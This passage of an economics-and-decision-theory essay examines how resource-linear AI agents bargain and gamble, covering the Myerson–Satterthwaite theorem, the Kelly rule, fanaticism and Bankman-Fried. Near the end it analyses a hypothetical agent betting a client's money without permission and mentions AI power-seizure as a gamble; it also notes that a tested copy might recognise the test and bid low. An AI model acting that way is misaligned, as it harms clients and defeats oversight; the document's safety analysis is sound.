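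Dividing the gain was a harder problem. Christoffersen and colleagues found that if two or more agents may propose contracts, the total can fall short of the maximum, because one agent may use its own proposal to improve what it would get by rejecting another's. With a single proposer, the total is as large as possible, but the proposer can take the entire gain. The researchers suggest that designers who want a fairer result could limit the size of the transfers, though this might reduce the total.

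## Why private information can still block agreement

The learning agents that signed contracts could all see the full state of the game, so they had no private values. Bargaining is harder when each agent knows only its own value and one of them already owns what the other wants. Suppose B owns the dataset and A wants to buy it with hours of compute. As before, each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 hours. A sale can benefit both whenever A values the dataset more than B does. But A does better if B thinks A's value is low, and B does better if A thinks B's value is high, so they can fail to agree even when some price would suit both.

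### The impossibility theorem

Better bargaining rules can make these failures rarer, but no rules can prevent them altogether. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this under four assumptions:

- One agent owns a single indivisible object, and the other may buy it.
- Each agent knows its own value and treats the other's as a random number, independent of its own.
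- Each value could lie anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap, so either agent might turn out to value the object more.
- Both agents are risk-neutral, and each one's utility is the value of the object, if it has it, plus the money it holds.

We might want a bargaining procedure to be efficient, incentive-compatible, individually rational and budget-balanced, but Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure has all four properties. An efficient procedure always gives the object to whichever agent values it more. Incentive-compatible here means that honesty is each agent's best choice if it expects the other to be honest. In an individually rational procedure, an agent that knows its own value never expects to do better by refusing to take part. In a budget-balanced procedure, the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

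The theorem still applies to AI systems that value compute linearly, because the risk-neutral agents it assumes, with utility v(x) + m, are resource-linear. Of the two mechanisms that worked when nobody owned the dataset, VCG isn't budget-balanced here, and the expected-externality mechanism may leave an owner worse off than staying out. An owner who values the dataset at 80 hours, for example, would expect only about 49 hours from taking part.

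The theorem also covers haggling over many rounds and any other bargaining procedure, because of an argument known as the revelation principle. Given any procedure and the agents' equilibrium strategies, an operator could privately ask each agent for its value, work out what the agent would have done with that value, and carry out the result. If an agent had a reason to lie to the operator, it would also have had a reason to act differently in the original procedure, so its strategy would not have been an equilibrium strategy. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to consider procedures in which agents report their values honestly.

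### What honesty costs

Suppose the operator uses VCG payments. If A reports a value of 80 hours and B reports 60, A gets the dataset and pays 60, while B receives 80. Neither agent can improve its price by lying, because each price depends only on the other's report. But each agent gains 20 hours from a sale that creates only 20 in total, so the operator has to add the other 20. Averaged over all possible values, including those at which no sale takes place, the expected gain per trade opportunity is 16.7 hours, and the operator has to add the same amount.

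No other scheme is cheaper. If the dataset always goes to the agent that values it more, A's chance of getting it, in percent, equals A's value. If A's value is 51 but it acts as if it were 50, it gets the dataset half the time and makes the same average payment as an agent with a value of 50, but the dataset is worth an hour more to it. Honesty is therefore its best choice only if it expects to gain at least half an hour more than an agent with a value of 50 does. Adding up these steps from zero shows that an agent with a value of v must expect to gain at least v²/200 hours, which is 32 hours for a value of 80. Economists call this gain an information rent, because the agent earns it by knowing something the other side doesn't.

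B earns a rent too, but B's rent is larger when its value is lower, so we measure how far that value is below 100. With a value of 60, B must expect to gain at least 8 hours. On average, each agent's rent is 16.7 hours, for a total of 33.3, but the sale creates only half that total.

For other distributions, the smallest sufficient subsidy is the integral of (1 − F_A(t)) × F_B(t) over the range where the two intervals overlap. F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the probabilities that A's value and B's value are below t, so the integrand is the chance that a price of t would suit both. If the intervals don't overlap, no subsidy is necessary, because there is no uncertainty about whether a sale is worthwhile. For example, if A's value is always above 60 and B's is always below 40, they can trade at 50 every time.

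Without a subsidy, the agents must give up some sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that when both values are uniform from 0 to 100, the best feasible mechanism transfers the dataset only if A's value exceeds B's by at least 25. Sales then happen in 28 percent of cases instead of 50 percent. Since the agents miss only the sales with the smallest gains, they still get 14.1 of the 16.7 hours, or 84 percent.

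A simple game can achieve this: the agents name prices simultaneously, and if A's price is higher than B's, they trade at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which A names two-thirds of its value plus 8.3, and B names two-thirds of its value plus 25. With values of 80 and 60, A offers 61.7 and B asks for 65, so they don't trade, although a sale would have created a surplus of 20 hours. If B's value were 50, it would ask for 58.3, and they would trade at 60.

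The agents in this game must know the distribution of each other's values to choose their prices well. With a fixed price of 50, they don't need to know it, because each only has to say yes or no. The fixed price yields 12.5 hours on average, or 75 percent of the possible gain. According to *Ex-post constrained-efficient bilateral trade with risk-averse traders*, when traders are risk-neutral, the optimal mechanisms that don't rely on the distribution of values amount to posted prices or lotteries over posted prices.

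An operator that runs the marketplace for its own profit will cause larger losses. In this example, it does best by offering B 50 hours less than A's value and charging A 50 hours more than B's value. Sales then happen only when A's value exceeds B's by at least 50 hours. The average gain, counting cases with no sale, is 8.3 hours, and the operator keeps half of it.

The theorem rules out only exact efficiency, and agents can sometimes come very close to it. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 is efficient because a sale is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. If each value had even a small chance of falling anywhere between its two possible values, no feasible mechanism would be exactly efficient, but the price of 2 would still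 realise nearly all the gains from trade.

Human bargainers may also lose gains from trade for reasons other than private information. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen studied about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in wholesale auctions. He estimated that the best mechanism under private information would be close to fully efficient, and that the actual bargaining fell short of it. AI agents that followed a good mechanism might therefore do better than human negotiators, even though the theorem applies to them.

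Dealing with many agents or many items also helps. Thomas Gresik and Satterthwaite calculated that, when values are uniform, a market with six buyers and six sellers of single items can realise 99.31 percent of the possible gains. Two agents that negotiate over hundreds of unrelated items can link the decisions. For example, if about a quarter of an agent's values should be above 75, an operator can let it claim such values for only a quarter of the items. The agent then does best to save those claims for the items it values most.

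Linearity itself helps only if the agents' values are correlated. Garratt and Pycia note that in 1992, Preston McAfee and Philip Reny brought trade between a buyer and a seller as close to efficiency as desired by using bets like Crémer and McLean's, which suit risk-neutral agents.

### Starting with shared ownership

The theorem assumes that one agent owns the whole object. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, study agents who own shares and want to transfer the whole to one of them. They assume that everyone's value comes from the same distribution, and that a half share is worth half as much as the whole. They prove that partners with equal shares can always do this efficiently, whatever the distribution, without a subsidy or an expected loss for anyone.

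Suppose A and B each own half of the dataset. They submit sealed bids, the higher bidder gets the dataset, and each pays its own bid to the other. In equilibrium, an agent that values the dataset at v bids v²/200, so the payments are the same as under the expected-externality mechanism. With values of 80 for A and 60 for B, A again gets the dataset for a net payment of 14 hours.

Both agents expect to gain by taking part, whatever their values. An agent with value v wins with probability v/100 and, on average, hands over v²/200 hours and receives 16.7, so taking part is worth v²/200 + 16.7 hours to it. Its half share is worth v/2 hours. The difference is smallest when v = 50, where taking part is worth 29.2 hours and the half share is worth 25, so every agent expects to gain at least 4.2 hours.

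The worst-off agent has a value in the middle of the range because it expects to win half the time, which equals its initial share. On average it is neither a buyer nor a seller, so it gains nothing by overstating or understating its value and doesn't need a rent. A sole owner is always a potential seller, and is hardest to satisfy when its value is 100.

The same calculation works for unequal shares. If A owns a share r, its expected gain from the bidding is smallest when its value is 100r, where it equals 16.7 − 50r². The agents can use a side payment to compensate the larger owner, provided that their two worst-case gains add up to at least zero:

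33.3 − 50(r² + (1 − r)²) ≥ 0.

This holds as long as neither agent owns more than about 79 percent. If one agent owns everything, the left side is −16.7, the subsidy Myerson and Satterthwaite found. So when values are private, who starts with the rights can determine whether an efficient agreement is possible, even for quasilinear agents, unlike in Coase's argument, where values are public.

However, an agent that expects to gain before it sees the other's bid can still lose. In the example above, B gives up a half share that it values at 30 hours and receives 14. B expected to gain 4.7 hours before it saw A's bid, but afterward it would rather back out. The procedure therefore requires agents to commit before the bidding, and a risk-averse agent might refuse.

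Cramton and colleagues wrote about this because the US Federal Communications Commission planned to allocate cellular-telephone licences by lottery. A lottery creates a sole owner, who can't always resell efficiently. The applicants would do better to treat their equal chances of winning as equal shares and use the bidding game to decide who gets the licence. A designer allocating a resource among AI agents could likewise give them joint rights before they bid for it.

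Many two-person partnerships use a simpler rule, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. This is less efficient because the first partner names a price closer to the middle than its own value. If A's value is 80, its best price for the whole dataset is 65. If B's value is 70, B buys at that price, although A values the dataset more.

Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the analysis to two risk-neutral agents and two different assets. Each agent has private values for each asset and for the pair. If the assets are complements (the pair is worth more than the two assets' separate values combined), efficient trade can be possible when each agent owns one, but never when one agent owns both. If the assets are substitutes, the pattern reverses.

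For example, suppose A owns a dataset and B owns its labels, and each is much more useful with the other. Each agent would pay a lot to complete the pair, often enough to cover what the other needs to sell and be honest. If A owned both, the assets would always belong together, so the agents would be bargaining over a single object. When the assets are substitutes, a sole owner may gain by selling one and keeping the other. Figueroa and Skreta's result for that case allows owning both assets to be worse than owning one, as with patents that carry maintenance fees, so it may not apply to assets that an owner can discard for free.

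### Agents that aren't quasilinear

Garratt and Pycia show that efficient trade can become possible when utility is not quasilinear. In one of their examples, agents have utility (1 + θx)m, so money is worth more to them if they also have the good. Each agent's θ is private and can be anything from 0 to 1.

The earlier pair with θ = 0.25 could not agree on a sale. A, with 400 hours of compute, would give at most 80 of them for the dataset, and B, who owns it and has 360 hours, would want at least 90. They can agree on a lottery in which the winner gets the dataset and all 760 hours, and the loser gets nothing. B wins with probability 360/760, or about 47 percent.

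- B's utility without the lottery is 1.25 × 360 = 450. With the lottery it is 360/760 × 1.25 × 760, which is also 450.
- A's utility without the lottery is 400. With the lottery it is 400/760 × 1.25 × 760 = 500.

Both agents are willing to take part whatever θ is, since B always breaks even and A never loses. Neither has a reason to lie about θ, because the odds depend only on how much compute each agent brings. Garratt and Pycia add that the example works for any distribution of θ, even if the two agents' values are correlated.

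The lottery is efficient because money is worth more to whichever agent gets the dataset. If either agent might get it and they would share the money, both can gain by moving money towards the winner until the winner has everything. After that, no change can benefit one agent without hurting the other.

The outcome here can be efficient even when the dataset doesn't go to the agent that values it most. If A's θ is zero, A has no use for the dataset but still wins the lottery more than half the time. When A wins, the outcome is efficient in the technical sense because B has nothing left to offer for the dataset.

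The agents in Garratt and Pycia's model have utility that is linear in money, but they reach agreement by gambling everything they own. Agents with utility v(x) + m would be indifferent to a fair bet on their compute, so adding such a bet to the sale would create no gain to cover their information rents.

Risk-averse agents can gain from lotteries in a different way. In the February 2015 draft, Garratt and Pycia consider agents with utility θx + log(m). Efficient contracts use a lottery to decide who gets the good, but the amount of money each agent receives doesn't depend on the result. An agent that reports a higher θ generally gets the good more often but receives less money. In their numerical example, θ is uniform from 2 to 100. A seller with a θ of 51 who tells the truth keeps the good 50.5 percent of the time. If it reports 2, it gets more money but keeps the good only 43.3 percent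 of the time, and its expected utility falls from 24.9 to 22.0. However, the example is extreme because the seller starts with only about one part in 10²² of the money.

Garratt and Pycia's general result in 2014 was that efficient trade is possible for almost any starting division of money when the range of private values is narrow enough. It applies to agents whose utility is strictly concave in money and who will pay more for the good as they get richer. In their 2015 draft, they add that the scope for efficient trade shrinks as utility approaches the quasilinear form. In the 2023 version, they claim more broadly that sufficiently large risk aversion or wealth effects also make efficient trade possible, and that two parties can trade efficiently despite substantial private information under "empirically-grounded" assumptions.

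If that claim is right, the impossibility theorem may matter less for people than economists have usually supposed. But the theorem applies most directly to an AI system whose utility is close to linear, because such a system has neither the risk aversion nor the wealth effects that Garratt and Pycia rely on. *Ex-post constrained-efficient bilateral trade with risk-averse traders* supports this by showing that simple mechanisms generally approach full efficiency in its setting as the traders' risk aversion grows without limit.

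### Proving a value

Capable AI systems might avoid the problem by proving their values to each other. People can't let others inspect their minds, but an AI system could in principle let others inspect its code, test copies of it, or check a record of its past choices. If A could prove that its value is 80 and B that its value is 60, they could agree on any price in between, and the theorem would no longer apply.

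Agents may have a reason to disclose their values voluntarily. Suppose sellers charge silent buyers a price suited to the average buyer. A buyer with a value of 20 then gains by proving it. Once such buyers have done so, a silent buyer probably has a higher value, so sellers raise the price for silent buyers, and buyers with somewhat higher values also want to prove theirs. If buyers can prove their values easily and reliably, this can continue until only those with the highest values remain silent.

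Even an inexact proof of the agents' values helps. If disclosure narrows both values to the same 20-hour range, the best mechanism loses about half an hour on average, compared with 2.6 hours when both values could be anywhere from 0 to 100. If disclosure shows that A's value is above 70 and B's is below 70, both agents gain from trading at a price of 70.

Even so, it is unclear what an AI system would have to show. A dataset's value to an agent depends on its plans, its other resources and its forecasts, and may not exist as a number anywhere in the system. Garratt and Pycia consider it natural to treat preferences as unobservable, unlike money holdings, which others can verify. An agent could prove that it has 400 hours of compute much more easily than that it would give up 80 of them for a dataset. Testing a copy of the agent would not reliably reveal its valuation if the copy could recognise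 the test and bid low. If the agent negotiates for a client, the private information may belong to the client, and inspecting the agent would not reveal it.

Developers might also adapt to inspection. If sellers inspect AI buyers and base prices on the values they find, a developer could gain by building a buyer that really does place a low value on datasets. Inspection would then confirm that low value, and the dataset might stay with its owner even though the developer had more use for it.

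Disclosure also affects who gets the gain. If A reveals its value and B can make a final offer, B will charge nearly 80. The agents could avoid this by giving their evidence to a trusted program that reveals only whether they should trade and at what price. They would first have to agree on how the program sets the price. In a conflict, agents might also bluff about their strength, and proving what the dataset is worth to them would not prevent that.

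Agents that can make binding commitments can avoid the need for proof by agreeing on a procedure before either learns its value. If B owns the dataset, B initially expects it to be worth 50 hours. Under the expected-externality mechanism, each agent expects 33.3 hours, so if A gives B 25 hours in advance, B expects 58.3 and A expects 8.3. Both gain, and the dataset always goes to the agent that values it more. But if B then learns that the dataset is worth 100 hours to it, it will expect only 91.7 hours from the agreement and will want to withdraw.

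## Why resource-linear agents accept all-or-nothing gambles

Crémer and McLean's side bets work because a risk-neutral agent accepts a bet that breaks even on average, however high the stakes. More dangerously, because a resource-linear agent is indifferent to the size of the stakes, it will stake everything it has on a bet that is even slightly favourable on average.

### The argument and its premises

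The conclusion follows from three premises:

- The agent is resource-linear over the whole range of amounts it might end up with.
- The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
- The bet has a positive expected gain, after counting everything the agent would give up by losing.

Suppose the agent holds w units and can stake any fraction f of them on a bet that doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it. On average it ends up with w × (1 + f(2p − 1)). If p is 0.51, this is w × (1 + 0.02f), which is highest when the agent stakes everything (f = 1). If p is 0.49, the average is highest when it stakes nothing (f = 0). The agent never has a reason to choose a fraction in between, because each unit it stakes changes the average by the same amount. The amount it holds doesn't matter either, so it will stake a million units as readily as a hundred.

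Agents with curved utility functions behave very differently. The table shows how much each would stake on a single bet with a 51 percent chance of winning.

| Utility of holding w units | Stake when holding 100 | Stake when holding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| w (linear) | 100 | 1,000 |
| √w | 4 | 40 |
| log w | 2 | 20 |
| 1 − exp(−0.01w) (CARA) | 2 | 2 |

The third premise needs care because an agent that loses the bet may lose more than its stake. Suppose an agent with 100 units is offered a 51% chance of doubling whatever it stakes, and expects future income worth 10 units that it would lose if it went bankrupt. Staking everything is worth 0.51 × 210, or about 107 units, and refusing is worth 110, so it refuses. But if it can choose its stake, it will hold back just enough to stay solvent and bet the rest.

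We can avoid the conclusion only by rejecting a premise. Forethought's proposal to train AI systems towards CARA (constant absolute risk aversion) preferences would make the first premise false. Some philosophers reject the second because of problems involving very small probabilities.

### Ten rounds of double-or-nothing

Suppose the agent can play this bet ten times in a row. In the last round it stakes everything, which turns each unit it holds into 1.02 units on average. Each unit it carries into that round is therefore worth 1.02 to the agent, however many it has, so its utility in the ninth round is still linear and it stakes everything then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

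After ten rounds, the agent holds on average 1.02¹⁰, or 1.22, times its starting amount. But it keeps anything only if it wins every round, which has a probability of 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12 percent. In that case, it holds 1,024 times its starting amount. After a hundred rounds, the average is 7.2 times the starting amount, and the chance of having anything left is about 6 in 10³⁰.

If a million such agents each started with one unit and played ten independent rounds, about 1,190 would end up with 1,024 units each and the rest with nothing, for a total of 1.22 million units. An agent that values its own holdings linearly accepts the gamble for the same reason as someone who cares only about the group's total, even though the agent will almost certainly end up with nothing.

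### What the Kelly rule shows

Gamblers and investors often object that nobody who wanted to get rich would bet like this. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much to stake to make wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. For double-or-nothing, *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* gives this stake as a fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth, which is 2 percent here.

After ten rounds, a Kelly bettor has between 0.82 and 1.22 times its starting amount, and 1.004 times on average. Its best possible result, after ten wins, equals the linear agent's average. Its wealth grows slowly because a 51 percent coin offers a small advantage. After 1,000 rounds, its median wealth is 1.22 times the starting amount, and it has about a 39 percent chance of having less than it started with. By then, the linear agent's chance of having anything left is about 1 in 10²⁹².

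Over a long enough series, the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up ahead of anyone who stakes a different constant fraction. The economist Paul Samuelson, the rule's best-known critic, conceded this in the first sentence of *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979). His objection, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), is that a bettor who almost certainly ends up ahead may still not have the highest expected utility. He shows that for an agent with utility proportional to x^γ/γ, the Kelly rule is never optimal or even a good approximation, however long the series, for any γ except zero. This includes linear utility, where γ = 1. After a hundred rounds, the Kelly bettor has on average 1.04 times its starting amount, and the linear agent has 7.2 times.

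The Kelly rule maximises expected utility only for an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Ross (1999) points out that calling every other strategy irrational therefore means calling every other utility function irrational. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends the rule as a practical guide for investors but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He also shows that the rule can lead to heavy losses. In a simulation of 1,000 trials, each with 700 bets that returned an average of 1.14 for every 1 staked, Kelly bettors started with 1,000 units and finished with a median of 17,269, but one finished with 18. Bettors who staked half as much had a median of 8,043 and a worst result of 145.

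*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* offers a different defence, arguing that a gambler lives through one history and so should care about how fast wealth grows over time instead of the average over many parallel gamblers. The calculation is mathematically equivalent to using logarithmic utility. The argument may persuade someone who is unsure what to want, but it doesn't identify a mistake by the linear agent, which knows that it will probably lose everything and considers the small chance of 1,024 units sufficient compensation.

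*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026; Larry Samuelson, not Paul) describes more generally how such agents behave over long horizons, using a model in which an agent chooses a policy once and then lets its wealth multiply over many periods. Suppose an agent stakes half its wealth on our coin in each of 1,000 rounds. In a typical history, it wins about 51 percent of the rounds and ends up with less than 10⁻⁵⁷ of its starting wealth. Its average final wealth, however, is about 21,000 times its starting wealth. Nearly all of this average comes from histories in which it wins about 76 percent of the rounds, and the chance of winning at least that often is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰.

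Eden and colleagues show that a risk-neutral agent evaluates each policy as if one unlikely frequency of wins were going to occur. It chooses that frequency by weighing how much wealth would grow against how improbable the frequency is. As a result, it bets like a Kelly bettor with overoptimistic beliefs. In the coin game, it bets like a Kelly bettor who is certain of winning every round, and so stakes all its wealth each time.

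They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, such an agent wouldn't sacrifice any fixed fraction of its growth rate for a perfect forecast of how often it will win. Its policy is already the best one for the win frequency that contributes most to its expected resources. The forecast would help in ordinary histories, but these contribute almost nothing to the expectation. This result concerns growth rates in the limit, so the agent might still give up a one-time amount of resources for the forecast.

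### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and pays the player 2 units if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The first tails comes on toss N with probability 1/2ᴺ and pays 2ᴺ, so each possible value of N adds one unit to the average payout. There are infinitely many values, so the average is infinite. An agent whose utility is linear and has no upper limit would give any finite amount to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century to explain why people won't. An agent with log utility and 1,000 units would pay about 11.

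Unlimited linear utility leads to several formal paradoxes, which go beyond strange advice:

- Suppose the agent has played the game and won 1,024 units. It would give these up, plus a fee, to play again, since a new game is worth more to it than any finite amount. The same is true whatever it won. So before it learns the result, it should already be willing to pay a fee to exchange its winnings for those of a second, identical game. It would then be paying for something exactly like what it has.
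- Adding one unit to every payout makes the game better in every case, but the average is infinite either way, so expected utility does not favour the improved game.
- If the agent can play double-or-nothing for as long as it likes, stopping after eleven rounds is better than stopping after ten, and stopping after twelve is better still. Every stopping point is worse than a later one, but an agent that never stops is certain to lose everything.

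None of this happens if payouts have a ceiling. Suppose the game can't pay more than 10⁸⁰ units, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The first 265 values of N contribute one unit each and the rest contribute about 1.7 in total, so the game is worth about 267 units. An agent whose utility is linear up to this limit and flat beyond it assigns a finite value to every gamble. It therefore always prefers the improved game, as long as the extra unit still adds utility, and always has a best time to stop.

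The agent still pays far more for the game than most people would. If it pays 266 units, it has a 1 in 256 chance of winning more than that. Half of the game's value comes from payouts above 10⁴⁰, which it has about a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of receiving. The operator's funds matter much more than the physical limit. If the operator has only a million units, the game is worth about 21 units, and doubling those funds adds only one more.

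The limit doesn't prevent extreme double-or-nothing bets either. An agent that starts with one unit and can play 265 rounds will stake everything it has every round. On average it ends up with about 190 units, but its chance of having anything left is about 3 in 10⁷⁸.

A limit makes the agent more careful if it has plenty of time. With unlimited rounds, it could almost certainly reach 10⁸⁰ units by staking 2 percent of its resources each time, so it would have no reason to risk everything at the start. This would typically take about 920,000 rounds, and the strategy doesn't help with a bet offered only once.

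### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever reasonable to give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills you immediately, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you, your family and your friends happy lives of a trillion years. That is a thousand years each on average, so an agent that valued years linearly would drink it. Most people find this absurd, but several philosophers have shown that the alternatives also have problems.

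Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance that your ticket works is less than 1 in 10²¹.

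"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" shows that any theory for ranking all-or-nothing gambles must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory prefers an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite payoff to any sure thing, however good. A timid theory sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large increase in the payoff because it comes with a tiny reduction in probability. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

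The proof starts with a sure payoff. If a theory isn't timid, we can keep finding a larger payoff that makes up for a slightly lower probability, until the probability is as small as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble in the series must be better than the sure payoff, which makes the theory reckless.

Whether an agent that maximises expected value is reckless or timid depends entirely on whether value has an upper bound. If it has none, then for any probability p some payoff is worth more than 1/p times the sure one, so the agent prefers the gamble and is reckless. If value is bounded, the agent is timid. An agent that is linear without limit is therefore reckless, while one that is linear up to a limit is timid in the strict sense, though the limit may be so high that this hardly matters. With a limit of 10⁸⁰ years, the agent would stop after 80 of the devil's exchanges,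 when its ticket would still have a 92 percent chance of working. The coin game's offers are much less generous than the devil's, so an agent with the same limit would keep playing until it was almost certain to lose.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept the reckless view. Its main example is a choice between two ways of spending $2,000. One charity will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other researches positronium and has a tiny chance of bringing about astronomically many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value favours the research. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects this conclusion must turn down trades that seem attractive, and must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. He also argues that their rankings must depend on remote events they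 can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

With bounded utility, you may need to know how happy ancient Egyptians were to decide what to do now. Suppose the utility of a total amount of good T is T/(T + 100), which can never exceed 1. You can add 10 units for certain, or take a 9 percent chance of adding 1,000. If the world contains no other good, the sure 10 units are better, raising expected utility by 0.091 against 0.082 for the gamble. If ancient Egyptians already enjoyed 100 units, the gamble is better, raising it by 0.038 against 0.024. With linear utility, those 100 units would not affect the choice.

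This objection is strongest against theories about how much good the world contains. For an agent that cares about its own holdings, the wealth it already has is the equivalent of ancient Egypt, and we expect wealth to affect choices about risk.

CARA agents avoid the problem completely, because existing wealth doesn't affect their comparisons. But they are extremely sensitive to tiny chances of loss. Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 holds 10,000 units and faces a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of losing them all. It would pay about 790 units to remove this risk, while a linear agent would pay essentially nothing. Replacing an AI system's linear preferences with CARA preferences would therefore stop it from chasing tiny chances of vast gains, but it might then spend heavily to prevent very unlikely disasters.

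There are also strong arguments against recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, much as the St. Petersburg game does. They argue that a reckless agent would also have to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. They also find that if an agent is unsure which theory of value is right and maximises expected utility across the theories, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes the agent reckless. They consider both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods, and don't find giving up transitivity an attractive solution.

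Another problem, often called Pascal's mugging, is that a reckless agent is easy to exploit. Suppose a stranger promises an agent 10⁸⁰ units tomorrow in exchange for 100 today. If the agent values resources linearly up to that amount, it should accept unless it puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth below 1 in 10⁷⁸. An agent could resist by trusting larger promises less, but its trust would have to fall at least as fast as the promised amount rises.

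According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney argues against any rule that forbids acting on tiny probabilities, but doesn't conclude that we must act on them. He suggests that rational preferences may be incomplete, so an agent could reasonably choose either option.

This debate is about what agents ought to prefer, so it doesn't change the prediction that an agent whose utility is linear over the relevant range will accept the gambles. The debate matters more for agents that are still working out what to value, and for people deciding what preferences to give AI agents.

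### Sam Bankman-Fried's answer

The best-known human example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give most of his wealth away. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that they should. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

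He accepted the gamble "with one caveat", though people often repeat his answer as a simple yes. The caveat was that the two Earths must not interact. Otherwise, people from the first Earth might eventually have settled the second one anyway, and the game wouldn't double the value. He added that he would want to know how anyone could be sure of the odds, then agreed to consider the pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he replied, "Well, not necessarily", and said that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

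He was right that survival is possible over any fixed number of rounds, though the probability of surviving a hundred would be about 6 in 10³⁰. His claim fails if the game never ends, because the chance of surviving forever is zero. He was more cautious about infinite payoffs, saying that linearity "breaks down a little bit" there and that nobody he knew of had thought about the problem and come away satisfied.

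His argument for risk neutrality depended on what he wanted money for. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* quotes the introduction to another interview with him, which compares a certain $1 billion with a gamble worth $1.5 billion on average that has a 90 percent chance of paying nothing. Someone who spends money on themselves soon runs out of useful things to buy, and should take the certain billion. Someone who wants to help as many people as possible may have a use for every additional dollar, and should consider the gamble. The same reasoning makes a paperclip maker linear in resources, and it fails in the same way if each extra dollar does less good than the last.

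FTX later failed, and a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). In March 2024, Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* returned to the exchange about the two Earths. The interview is weak evidence about why he committed the fraud, because he was answering a thought experiment and plenty of people commit fraud without any theory of risk. But unlike someone gambling their own savings, FTX's customers hadn't agreed to any bet.

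### Gambles with other people's resources

If a linear agent bets only what it owns, the consequences for everyone else are usually mild. When it loses, the other party to the bet gets richer and the agent has less power. The main exception is the rare agent that keeps winning. The one in 840 that wins ten rounds has 1,024 times its original resources, and people who trust it with a small budget may not want it to have a large one.

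The safety concern is mostly about gambles whose losses fall on others. Suppose an AI agent manages 1,000 units for a client and holds 60 units of its own. Without permission, it could make a bet with a 40 percent chance of doubling the client's money. If the bet succeeds, the agent keeps 100 units of the gain. If it fails, the client loses all 1,000 units and the agent forfeits its 60. On average, the client loses 240 units. A linear agent values the bet at 0.4 × 160 = 64 units, which is more than the 60 it already has, so it makes the bet. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the bet at about 38 units, so it declines.

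In this case, having a stake of its own restrains the risk-averse agent but not the linear one. If neither had anything to lose, both would take the bet, since a 40 percent chance of 100 units is better than nothing. So linear preferences aren't the only reason an agent might gamble with other people's resources, but they weaken a common safeguard, which is to make sure the agent has something valuable to lose.

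Even a linear agent that cares about the people affected may cause harm. In Cowen's game, Bankman-Fried counted everyone's welfare, not just his own, and still accepted a 49 percent chance of destroying it all. An impartial agent that adds up welfare linearly would impose that risk on billions of people, most of whom would presumably refuse it. If the agent had good goals but overestimated its chance of winning by a few percentage points, the bet would be bad even by its own standards, and if it lost, no one would be left to correct the mistake.

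Responsibility is another difficulty. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* warns that AI systems with reckless attitudes to risk could pose significant threats, whether developers designed them badly or matched them to reckless users, and that nobody may be accountable for the harm. A human fund manager who gambles with clients' money risks prison, which can deter even someone who is risk-neutral about money if the penalty is severe and likely enough. Deterring an AI system similarly would require finding something it wants to keep. An attempt to seize power, which Forethought analyses as a gamble of this kind, would put the most at stake for everyone else.

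## Why resource-linear agents do not stop acquiring

A resource-linear agent can acquire an enormous share of the available resources steadily, without gambling, and no amount is enough to make it stop. But many agents that aren't linear also prefer more to less, and there are arguments that almost any capable AI system would gather resources. We need to separate the effect of linearity from these weaker reasons for acquiring.

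### Wanting more without being linear

Economists call an agent non-satiated if it always prefers more of a resource to less. Linear agents are non-satiated, but so are CARA agents and agents whose utility is the square root or logarithm of what they hold. Non-satiation only requires the next unit to be worth something, whereas a linear agent values its billionth unit as much as its first.

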